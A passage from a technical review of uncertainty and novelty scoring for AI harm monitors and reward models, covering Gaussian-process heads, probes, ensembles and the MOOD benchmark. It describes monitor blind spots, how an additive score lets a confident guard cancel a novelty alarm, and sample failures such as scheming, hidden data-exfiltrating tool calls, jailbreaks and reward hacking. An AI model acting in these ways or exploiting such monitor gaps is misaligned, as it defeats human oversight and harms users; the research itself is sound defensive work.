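The argument treats prediction as a game against nature. The classifier has learned the label probabilities inside the training domain, but nature may choose any labels outside it. Suppose the classifier predicts a probability of harm q, and its loss is the squared difference between q and the true label, 0 or 1. The worst possible loss is the larger of q² and (1 − q)², which is almost 1 at q = 0.99995 and reaches its minimum of 0.25 at q = 0.5. The best strategy overall is to average the learned prediction with 0.5, weighting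 the learned prediction by the probability that the input is in the domain. If that probability is 0.1, a prediction of 0.99995 becomes 0.55. To compute this average, the classifier needs some measure of how far the input lies from its training data.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that this strategy is conservative, since real unfamiliar inputs are not always chosen to make the classifier wrong. The strategy can even be harmful for a monitor. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, an ordinary probe raises an alarm at (5, 40), but a probe that follows the minimax rule does not. Even odds also do not distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one. The argument is a good reason to measure familiarity, but the operator should keep this measure separate from the harm score.

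The definition itself is flawed, because average distance measures familiarity poorly when the data form clusters. In the earlier example with two groups of five points, the training example at (10, 0) has an average distance of 10.4 to the data, while the empty midpoint (0, 0) has an average distance of 10.0. A distance-aware classifier would therefore have to be less uncertain at the midpoint than at the training example. Squaring the distances widens the gap, with averages of 201 for the training example and 101 for the midpoint.

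Both papers give a Gaussian process as the classic model that satisfies the definition. It doesn't satisfy the definition as written, but it handles this example better than the definition would. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. The papers use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

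k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the kernel width. The correlation is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points many widths apart. With ℓ = 1 and noise variance 1, the variance after training is 0.33 at (10, 0) and 1.00 at the midpoint. Unlike the linear head, the Gaussian process correctly treats the gap between the clusters as unfamiliar.

### From a Gaussian process to an output layer

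An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row and column per training example, and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features, which turn the Gaussian process back into a Bayesian linear head.

1. Draw a matrix W of random Gaussian numbers and a vector b of random angles between 0 and 2π, and keep both fixed.
2. Convert the network's last hidden activations h into D new features, φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b).
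3. Train the output weights on these features, together with the rest of the network, in the ordinary way.
4. In the last pass over the training data, add up the precision matrix from the Laplace approximation, then invert it once.
5. For a new input, compute the logit and its variance, and apply the mean-field adjustment.

The second step works because the dot product of two feature vectors approximates the RBF kernel. Averaged over the random angle b, the product 2cos(w·h + b)cos(w·h′ + b) equals cos(w·(h − h′)). Averaging that over Gaussian values of w gives the RBF kernel. Both papers use D = 1,024, so the covariance matrix has about a million entries, however many training examples there are.

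The two papers differ in the fourth step. The 2020 version keeps a moving average of the precision over batches, which settles at roughly the contribution of a single batch, so the variance hardly reflects the amount of training data. The 2022 version sums the contributions of all batches and recommends the moving average only for endless streams of data.

SNGP also applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers, to limit feature collapse.

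### Why the variance levels off

A linear head's variance grows without limit as an input moves away from the data. A random-feature head's variance can't exceed about 1/λ, because its features are bounded cosines and the squared length of φ(h) is close to 1 for every input. An input many kernel widths from every training example is uncorrelated with all of them, so its variance returns to the value it had before training. The logit returns to about zero for the same reason, so the probability of harm returns to about 0.5.

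The kernel width determines where this happens. The table shows the variance at several distances from 100 training examples that all lie at one point, with λ = 1.

| Distance from the examples | Variance, width 1 | Variance, width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a width of 1, the head assigns about the same uncertainty to an input at distance 5 as to one at distance 30. With a width of 10, it treats an input at distance 2 as almost completely familiar. The right width depends on how far apart ordinary inputs lie, so neither value is correct in general.

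At the variance's ceiling of 1, the mean-field adjustment would lower a probability of 0.95 only to 0.92. The shrinking logit is therefore mainly what removes false confidence far from the data. The 2022 paper also multiplies all the variances by a constant chosen using held-out in-distribution data. This improves the probabilities but doesn't change how the variance ranks inputs, so it has little effect on OOD detection.

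In SNGP, the kernel width is 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the entries in the random matrix W. In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used s = 1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and s = 0.05 for one trained on ImageNet, giving widths of 1 and 20. At a distance of 5, the kernel is about 0.000004 with a width of 1 and 0.97 with a width of 20.

Random features add errors too. With 1,024 of them, the approximate kernel value for two unrelated inputs is typically off by about 0.03. In a one-dimensional test in the 2022 paper, the random-feature head closely followed an exact Gaussian process but added some periodic ripples.

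The errors can become serious when the training set is large and the kernel is narrow. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, all so far apart that the kernel between any two is nearly zero. An exact Gaussian process would still give a distant new input a variance of 1. With 1,024 features, however, the examples span every direction in feature space. If we ignore the Laplace weights, they add about 98 to the precision in each direction, so the variance is about 0.01 everywhere, even far from the data. A wider kernel or more features would reduce the problem.

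### What the experiments found

The 2022 paper tested SNGP's two components separately, on photographs (with CIFAR-10 as the training data) and on requests to a digital assistant. In the second test, BERT learned to recognise 150 kinds of request from 150 sentences each, then had to detect requests of other kinds. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | Unsupported requests |
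|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian-process head only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten classifiers | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 |

The Gaussian-process head produced the whole gain on photographs, but on text spectral normalisation added a further 0.028. SNGP was slightly better than the ensemble on text and took 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 84 for the ensemble. The ensemble did better on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are near-OOD.

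The 2020 paper reported a larger benefit from combining the two components. On house numbers, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct, was 0.990 for SNGP, 0.976 for the head alone and 0.964 for an ensemble. The papers also used different novelty scores. The 2022 results use the highest class probability, while the 2020 results use a score that depends on the overall size of the logits as well as their differences. With the 2020 score, SNGP's AUROC on house numbers in the 2022 paper rose from 0.960 to 0.984, a larger gain than replacing the output layer gave. As with the two-cloud probe, converting logits into probabilities discarded useful information.

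Plain Mahalanobis distance may do as well on text. It reached 0.979 on a fine-tuned BERT in the similar test by Ren and colleagues. Differences in training could explain a gap of 0.01, but the result gives an operator little reason to replace the output layer of a working classifier.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and say it matches an ensemble's OOD detection with little more computation than one model. Their assessment is based on earlier experiments and does not fit well with the near-OOD results in the table or with the driving test by Postels and colleagues, where SNGP did no better than output entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that SNGP has only one set of features, so it misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training might have found.

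In 2026, Hofman and colleagues tested methods including SNGP and the related variational Bayesian last layer, which learns a Gaussian distribution over the output weights during training. For far-OOD photographs, they single out two methods as clearly better than an ordinary classifier, both of which train several networks. But when they used uncertainty to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label, the variational last layer performed almost as well as the ensembles while using only one model. Choosing images to label is similar to the task of an operator who retrains a monitor on flagged inputs.

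### Gaussian-process probes

SNGP trains the whole network, which is rarely an option for a monitor on an existing language model. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a Gaussian process to the activations of a frozen, trained model. The method needs only labelled activations, not access to the model's training data, gradients or architecture.

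The Gaussian-process probe of Wang and colleagues places a distribution on the probability that an input has the positive label. With no data, this is a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1 and so assumes that most labels are clear-cut. Each labelled example adds 5 to one of the two parameters, depending on its label. A positive example gives Beta(5.1, 0.1) at that point, with a mean of 0.98. To extend this to nearby inputs, the method models the two parameters with two Gaussian processes and uses their difference as the logit. It approximates the Beta distribution so that the results have exact formulas and the probe needs no iterative training.

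The logit's variance is 4.8 before training. Training on one positive example lowers it to 1.4 at that example's location. Adding a negative example at the same point lowers it further, to 0.31, and the probability there is 0.5. An input unrelated to any example also has a probability of 0.5, but its variance is still 4.8. The variance therefore lets the probe distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which the original two-cloud probe couldn't do.

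Wang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured shapes, flipping half of the positive labels at random so that the correct probability for those images was 0.5. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a different resampling of the examples, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. The Gaussian-process probe's predictions centred on 0.5 when its confidence estimate was high.

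The probe's probabilities can still be misleading when it has very few examples. After training on one picture of a rabbit, it gave another rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding a picture of a dog as a negative example lowered this to 0.60.

For OOD detection, Wang and colleagues use the variance of the logit. The entropy of the Beta distribution would work poorly, because Beta(0.1, 0.1) is already concentrated near 0 and 1 and can look confident without any data. They tested the score on a network trained on the coloured shapes and on two large image models, ResNet-50 and CoCa. On each task, it performed about as well as the best of the other methods, which included nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance. But the OOD images were all random noise, which is about the easiest kind to detect, so the tests don't show whether the probe can detect that an image's subject is unfamiliar.

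The probe's variance is again a regularised Mahalanobis distance, similar to the length-normalised version from Müller and Hein. This is because its kernel appends a 1 to each activation vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the results, which is a linear kernel on vectors scaled to length 1. The length of the activation vector therefore has little effect. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of 0.98 once the 1 is added, so the probe treats them as nearly identical.

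Wang and colleagues point out the resemblance to Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that the distance did worse because there were fewer examples than features. The Gaussian process still works in this case because its prior supplies a variance in directions where the examples don't vary. Shrinkage would do the same for Mahalanobis distance, so the Gaussian process's advantage may come from regularisation alone.

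### When only the head is trained

A Gaussian-process head on a frozen language model keeps some of SNGP's properties. With an RBF kernel and enough random features, inputs whose activations lie far from all training activations still get a high variance and a probability near 0.5. The model's own answers don't change. But the guarantee no longer covers distances between conversations, only distances between activations.

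The SNGP papers illustrate the difference with two-dimensional data. A 12-layer network with a Gaussian-process head but no spectral normalisation was still most uncertain near the boundary between classes and much less uncertain far from the data. The papers attribute this to hidden layers that discarded information irrelevant to the labels. As noted earlier, a probe's labels can't cause a frozen language model to discard information.

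Freezing the model also means that the operator has to choose the kernel width. When SNGP trains the whole network, the hidden layers can adjust the scale of their activations to suit the kernel, but frozen activations have a fixed scale. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, random samples were about 90 apart, so with a width of 1 every ordinary input would have maximum variance. A width of 90 is more useful because it gives a kernel value of 0.60 between typical inputs. The median distance between training examples is a common starting point for the width.

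Even then, the head has the same dilution problem as Mahalanobis distance. A shift of five standard deviations in one direction lowers that kernel value only from 0.603 to 0.602. The RBF kernel also treats all directions alike, so the operator should first rescale the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Otherwise the directions with the largest variance will dominate the kernel value.

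The same mathematics applies to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, where a person has chosen the better one. With a Bayesian linear head on frozen features, the precision matrix becomes

λI + Σ p(1 − p)(φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ,

where a and b are the two answers in a pair and p is the predicted probability that a is better. Any feature that the two answers share cancels out. If both are always in the same language, for example, a feature that records only the language stays as uncertain as it was before training. A single answer can therefore have a high variance even when the data contain many like it. The variance of the difference between two candidate answers is more meaningful, because it measures whether the training pairs covered that kind of comparison.

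These experiments give little evidence of how well such heads would work on a harm monitor. The SNGP papers report tests on photographs, assistant requests and, in 2022, bacterial DNA, while Wang and colleagues tested only on images. The assistant requests are the closest case, but that test used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify 150 kinds of request. Most monitors have only two labels, and many read activations from a model that was never trained on those labels.

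## Ensembles and disagreement between monitors

A Bayesian output layer represents many possible weights for one classifier. An ensemble instead uses several trained classifiers, and the operator compares their scores. The scores should be similar on inputs where the training data determine the right score and may differ on other inputs, so the operator can use the size of the difference as a novelty score.

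Gillis and Trappenberg trace the modern version, the deep ensemble, to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, and their predicted probabilities are averaged. Most ensembles have about five members, and adding more improves the results only slightly. The method relies on many different networks fitting the training data about equally well, and training with different seeds tends to produce different ones. Deep ensembles have usually beaten approximate Bayesian methods at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, although Gillis and Trappenberg also cite work that recovered much of the benefit with less computation.

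The advantage of ensembles depends on the task. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, ensembles did well on far-OOD photographs, but a single network was hard to beat at choosing which predictions to withhold.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

Entropy provides a way to separate ambiguity from disagreement. For a monitor with two labels, the entropy of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

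It is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If M members give probabilities of harm p₁, …, p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average member entropy is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, is the epistemic part, called the mutual information. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member's probability was correct.

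| Members' probabilities of harm | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Five members that all output 0.5 and a three-to-two split have almost the same total entropy, but only the split has high mutual information. The last row illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss: mutual information stays low when the members differ but none is confident.

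Mutual information also stays low when every member is very confident, which is a more serious problem for a monitor. Suppose an operator trains a large ensemble of two-cloud probes, each on its own sample of 8,000 examples. At (1, 0), a typical harmful input, the members' logits average 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. At (5, 40), far outside the training data, they average 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The spread is about thirty times wider, but logits of 9 and 11 both give probabilities above 0.999. The mutual information is about 0.00015 bits at both points, so it can't distinguish them. Measures that compare the members' probabilities pair by pair have the same weakness. The spread of the logits does distinguish the points, so it is the better novelty score here.

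Mutual information can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the members are Gaussian-process heads. Far from the training data, each head's predicted probability returns to about 0.5, so the ensemble looks like the first row of the table. The operator then needs each head's own variance.

### Combining the scores

The system also has to combine the members' harm scores into a single score. The table compares four rules for doing this when each member's score is either 0.99 or 0.01.

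| Members at 0.99 | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Taking the maximum of the members' harm scores is the cautious rule, because one high score is enough to flag an input. Taking the minimum flags an input only when every member gives it a high score. Adding the variance raises the score of inputs on which the members disagree, which favours caution without making the result depend on one member alone.

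The effect on false positives depends on how often the members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five monitors flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If their false alarms are independent, flagging an input when any member does will flag 4.9% of ordinary traffic, while a majority vote will flag about one input in 100,000. If the five monitors always raise false alarms on the same inputs, both rules flag 1%. The operator should therefore use the calibration set to set the threshold on the combined score. To keep the overall rate at 1% with independent errors under the any-member rule, each member can flag only 0.2% of ordinary inputs, which lowers its recall.

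This calibration controls false alarms only on traffic like the calibration set. The members may disagree more often on harmless inputs of a new kind, and scores that use the maximum or the variance term will then produce more false alarms. The mean is less sensitive to a single erratic member, but only if the system averages probabilities rather than logits. If one member outputs a logit of 20 on such an input and the other four output −2, averaging the probabilities gives 0.30, while averaging the logits gives a probability of 0.92.

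Taking the highest score makes most sense when the ensemble's members detect different things. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for different kinds of harm and used the highest probability as the overall score. A request for one kind of harm should trigger only some of the probes, so disagreement between them isn't a sign of unfamiliar input. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probe recognised most harmful prompts from a new dataset when it read the middle layers, but on Qwen2-7B it classified many of them as safe. The harmless test prompts were school mathematics problems, which are unlikely to trigger any harm probe, so the test is a poor measure of the false alarms added by taking the highest score.

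### What reward-model ensembles showed

The most thorough early tests of ensembles on language models involved reward models. A chatbot trained with a reward model tends to produce answers that score highly without being good, known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles would prevent this.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. They compared the mean reward, the lowest reward and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. (A low reward is a warning, so the lowest reward corresponds to the highest harm score.)

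Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% over single reward models, or by about 75% when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels. With the flipped labels, choosing by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. When the researchers trained the chatbot on the rewards instead, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to eliminate it, which made the answers noticeably worse.

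Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with preference data from people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the sample of text each one saw. They fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

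Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original model's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. Combining the members' scores by mean, median or more cautious rules usually gave similar results, though taking the minimum was worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues got different results for these rules, so it is unclear from the two studies which one a monitor should use.

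But even the separately pretrained members shared several errors, and training on their combined reward amplified them:

- The share of helpful-assistant answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more of the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

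The members all scored these changes as improvements, so the variance gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The two-cloud ensemble also underestimates uncertainty at (5, 40), where every member gives a confident score.

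### Errors that members share

A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose the members' scores each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of M members then has error variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

while the variance between the members' scores is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ). With five members and ρ = 0.9, averaging reduces the error variance only to 0.92σ². The disagreement has a variance of just 0.1σ², so the ensemble looks much more certain than it should. More members would not help, because the average can't fall below 0.9σ².

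Shared training data are one cause of high correlation. If every harmful example in the training set is in English, changing the random seed won't help a monitor learn to recognize harmful text in Turkish. A shared pretrained model is another cause, as the fine-tuning ensembles showed. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that even independently trained members disagree less when the models are large.

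However, low correlation isn't enough to make a good ensemble. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that combining classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, but that measures of diversity predict an ensemble's accuracy imperfectly. It adds that researchers have combined safeguards for language models without measuring how much the safeguards' errors differ.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 language models on finding deliberate backdoors in short programs. The better monitors agreed with one another more because they found the same backdoors, while the weak ones disagreed mainly because each made different mistakes. As a result, the correlation between two monitors barely predicted how much combining them helped, and no panel chosen for low correlation beat the best single monitor on new attacks. Mixing model families brought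 no measurable benefit either.

That seems to conflict with the gain from separate pretraining in reward models. But Jha tested only one kind of task, and had too few strong monitors in most families to detect a small benefit. Jha also compared each panel with its best member rather than a typical one, which is a stricter test. For novelty detection, the main implication is that disagreement between weak monitors may be mostly noise. An operator should check how much the members disagree on ordinary inputs before treating disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

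### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble of regularised linear probes needs a source of variation other than the random seed. With a penalty on large weights, a probe's training loss is convex and has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights if training runs to convergence, and the resulting probes agree on every input.

One option is to train each probe on a resample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the training examples. But resampling can't create disagreement in directions where the training data don't vary. In the earlier example with 100 training examples at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the Bayesian head's variance was 1 at (0, 1). With regularised probes, every resample gives the second feature a weight of exactly zero, because the penalty removes any weight that doesn't improve the fit. The probes therefore agree exactly at both (0, 1) and (0, 1000).

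Anchored ensembles, another method that Gillis and Trappenberg describe, avoid this by pulling each member's weights towards a different random point instead of towards zero. If those points have variance 1, the members' outputs at (0, 1) again have variance 1. For a linear probe, this adds almost no computation.

Resampling the training data also doesn't stop probes from learning shortcuts. Suppose one feature measures real danger and another responds to the word "emergency", and in training both are always 1 for high-stakes messages and −1 for the rest. A regularised probe trained on any resample gives the two features equal weights, so it assigns a positive logit to a message about emergency exit doors with features (−0.5, 1). Two probes that each used a different one of the features would disagree about this message. Real activations don't separate into features this neatly, but training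 probes on different layers or different subsets of features is based on the same idea.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of probes from different layers. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Each ensemble averaged the scores of probes from six layers, one per layer, leaving out probes whose training loss stayed close to that of guessing. They compared these ensembles with single probes that read all six layers together, using SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second task alongside the one its user asked for.

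On most of the larger models, the designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89 and an ensemble of small neural networks reached 0.94, while both joint designs reached 0.98. The ensembles may have scored lower because averaging loses patterns that involve several layers at once. But the joint probes also read every token of the last exchange, while the ensembles read only one, so this may not explain the whole gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the ensembles to improve the lie score and did not test disagreement between layers as a novelty score.

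Training different types of probe on the same data looks less promising. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five types on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues. In distribution, they scored between 0.885 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. On conversations from another source, every type scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower, and the best reached 0.774. The similar drops suggest a common cause, though the scores don't show whether the probes failed on the same conversations. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, which read a 70-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.96 on the conversations from the other source, so reading a larger model may help more than adding probe types.

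The prompt may be a better source of variety. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer, the training data or the token pooling method. The best single probe improved the AUROC over the baseline by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the choice used the test results. An ensemble isn't given the type of deception in advance, and averaging would mix the right probe's score with those of the wrong ones.

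### Whole guard models or extra heads

The resources an ensemble needs depend mainly on how much of the network its members share. The table gives rough figures for five members. LoRA fine-tuning keeps a model's weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to its layers.

| Five members | Extra weights stored | Extra multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 8-billion-parameter guard models | 40 billion | 40 billion |
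| One such guard model with five LoRA versions | 8 billion, plus the small matrices | about 40 billion |
| Linear probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B | 41,000 | 41,000 |

LoRA saves storage but little computation, because each version changes the activations and needs its own pass through the model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the remaining overhead as a reason to seek alternatives to ensembles. The probes save less computation if they need extra text, because the monitored model has to process it. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, add a follow-up question after each of the agent's actions and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

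Sharing more of the network also limits what the ensemble can detect. *UMM-RM* (2025), reviewing earlier work on reward models, reports that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared model. For monitors, feature collapse makes this limit strict. If a layer maps different inputs to the same activations, adding heads to that layer can't separate them.

Separate guard models read the text directly, so they don't depend on the monitored model's activations. An operator could save compute by running them only when the probes disagree, but they would then never receive inputs on which all the probes are confidently wrong. Sending them a small random sample of the other inputs would at least let the operator estimate how often such errors occur.

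## How well the scores work on language-model monitors

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers, and few measured whether a novelty score helps a monitor catch harm it would otherwise miss. Feng and colleagues tested this in May 2026. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), compares a guard model alone with an ensemble of guard models and with combinations of a guard model and a novelty score.

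### A guard model with deliberate gaps

Developers have trained existing guard models on such a vast range of harmful inputs that unfamiliar ones are hard to find. Any new failure that researchers publish will probably enter the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on data that left out certain known failures.

The training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to a chatbot. A language model wrote the answers, with instructions on how harmful to be. A second model then judged how harmful each conversation actually was, which determined whether it was labelled safe or unsafe.

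Seven test sets contain failures missing from the training data. In four of them the prompts themselves are unusual:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends to have a software function that it lacks, or claims that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone, and doesn't mention it.
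- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security flaw.

In the other three, the prompts are like those in training but the answers are not:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user far beyond ordinary encouragement.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions.

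Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were new by having a language model look for each one in samples of the training and test data. It found few matches in the training data, except that it classed 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations as controlling. The researchers attribute most matches to the language model's mistakes. But the guard model also detected controlling answers far better than any other held-out failure, so this test set may be less novel than the rest.

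Each method's threshold is the score that 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations exceed, so about 22 conversations determine it. The result for each test set is the recall at that threshold.

### Adding the two scores

For the Mahalanobis score, Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe training conversations. For perplexity, they fine-tuned a language model on the same safe conversations. They then combined the guard model's harm score with a novelty score:

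S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall at a 1% false-positive rate on familiar unsafe conversations. This rule uses no examples of the held-out failures, which a real operator wouldn't have.

Because the two scores are added, a guard model that is confidently wrong can cancel the warning from the novelty score. This couldn't happen if either score could raise an alarm by itself. Suppose λ, the weight on the Mahalanobis distance, is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 10. A conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 80 gets −5 + 0.2 × 80 = 11, which raises an alarm. If the guard score is −9 and the distance is still 80, the total is 7 and there is no alarm.

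The table shows recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models.

| Test set | Guard alone | Ensemble of five | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
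| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance added, and 39.2% with both novelty scores added. The scores help modestly, but the best combination still misses about 61% of these failures.

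The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. All five members started from the same pretrained model, as in the fine-tuning ensembles of reward models, whose members shared many errors. On another language model, Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble gained 1.5 points.

Feng and colleagues also asked a general instruction-following model to rate each conversation's alignment from 0 to 100. Its recall averaged 18.2%, although its 14.7% on hidden tool calls was the best of any method. The model occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, which forced the alarm threshold to an extreme value. At five of the six model sizes tested, its recall was zero on every test set. Asking the model how certain it was and adding that to the guard score worked better, raising average recall on Gemma 2 9B to 41.2%.

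### Where the gain comes from

The Mahalanobis score improved the average for all six base models.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

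With both novelty scores, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times larger. The Gemma results were less regular, and adding both scores to the 27B model improved it by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

The choice of activations mattered more than these tables show. The 44.8% on Gemma 2 9B comes from the guard model's activations at the last token. Averaging them over all tokens gave 39.3%, and using the original model's activations at the last token gave 39.4%, both hardly better than using no novelty score. Feng and colleagues explain that the guard model's classifier reads the last token, so fine-tuning concentrates the relevant information there. They compared these options on the same test sets as the main results, so if they chose the activations based on that comparison, the 44.8% is somewhat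 optimistic. They tested only the last layer, so it is unknown whether an earlier layer would retain more of the relevant information.

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along the directions of greatest variance to see why some failures benefited more than others. Familiar conversations lay roughly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers also lay near this line, while function calls and insecure code lay far from it. The researchers report the largest gains for the failures farthest from the line, but they measure gains relative to the guard model's original recall. By this measure, the rise in recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2% is infinite, although recall on jailbreaks rose by far more percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

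The low recall on function calls is puzzling if their activations are so unusual. A λ that was too small does not fully explain it, because on Gemma 2 9B the same combination flagged nearly all of a harmless Swahili test set. More likely, the function-calling conversations stand out in a plot of two directions, but their total distance over thousands of directions is not extreme. Testing a Mahalanobis score without the guard model would help settle this, but the comparison does not include that test.

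Perplexity failed on function calls because only a few tokens in a deceptive call are unusual, whereas a sycophantic answer has many unusual tokens. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

### A stricter false alarm rate

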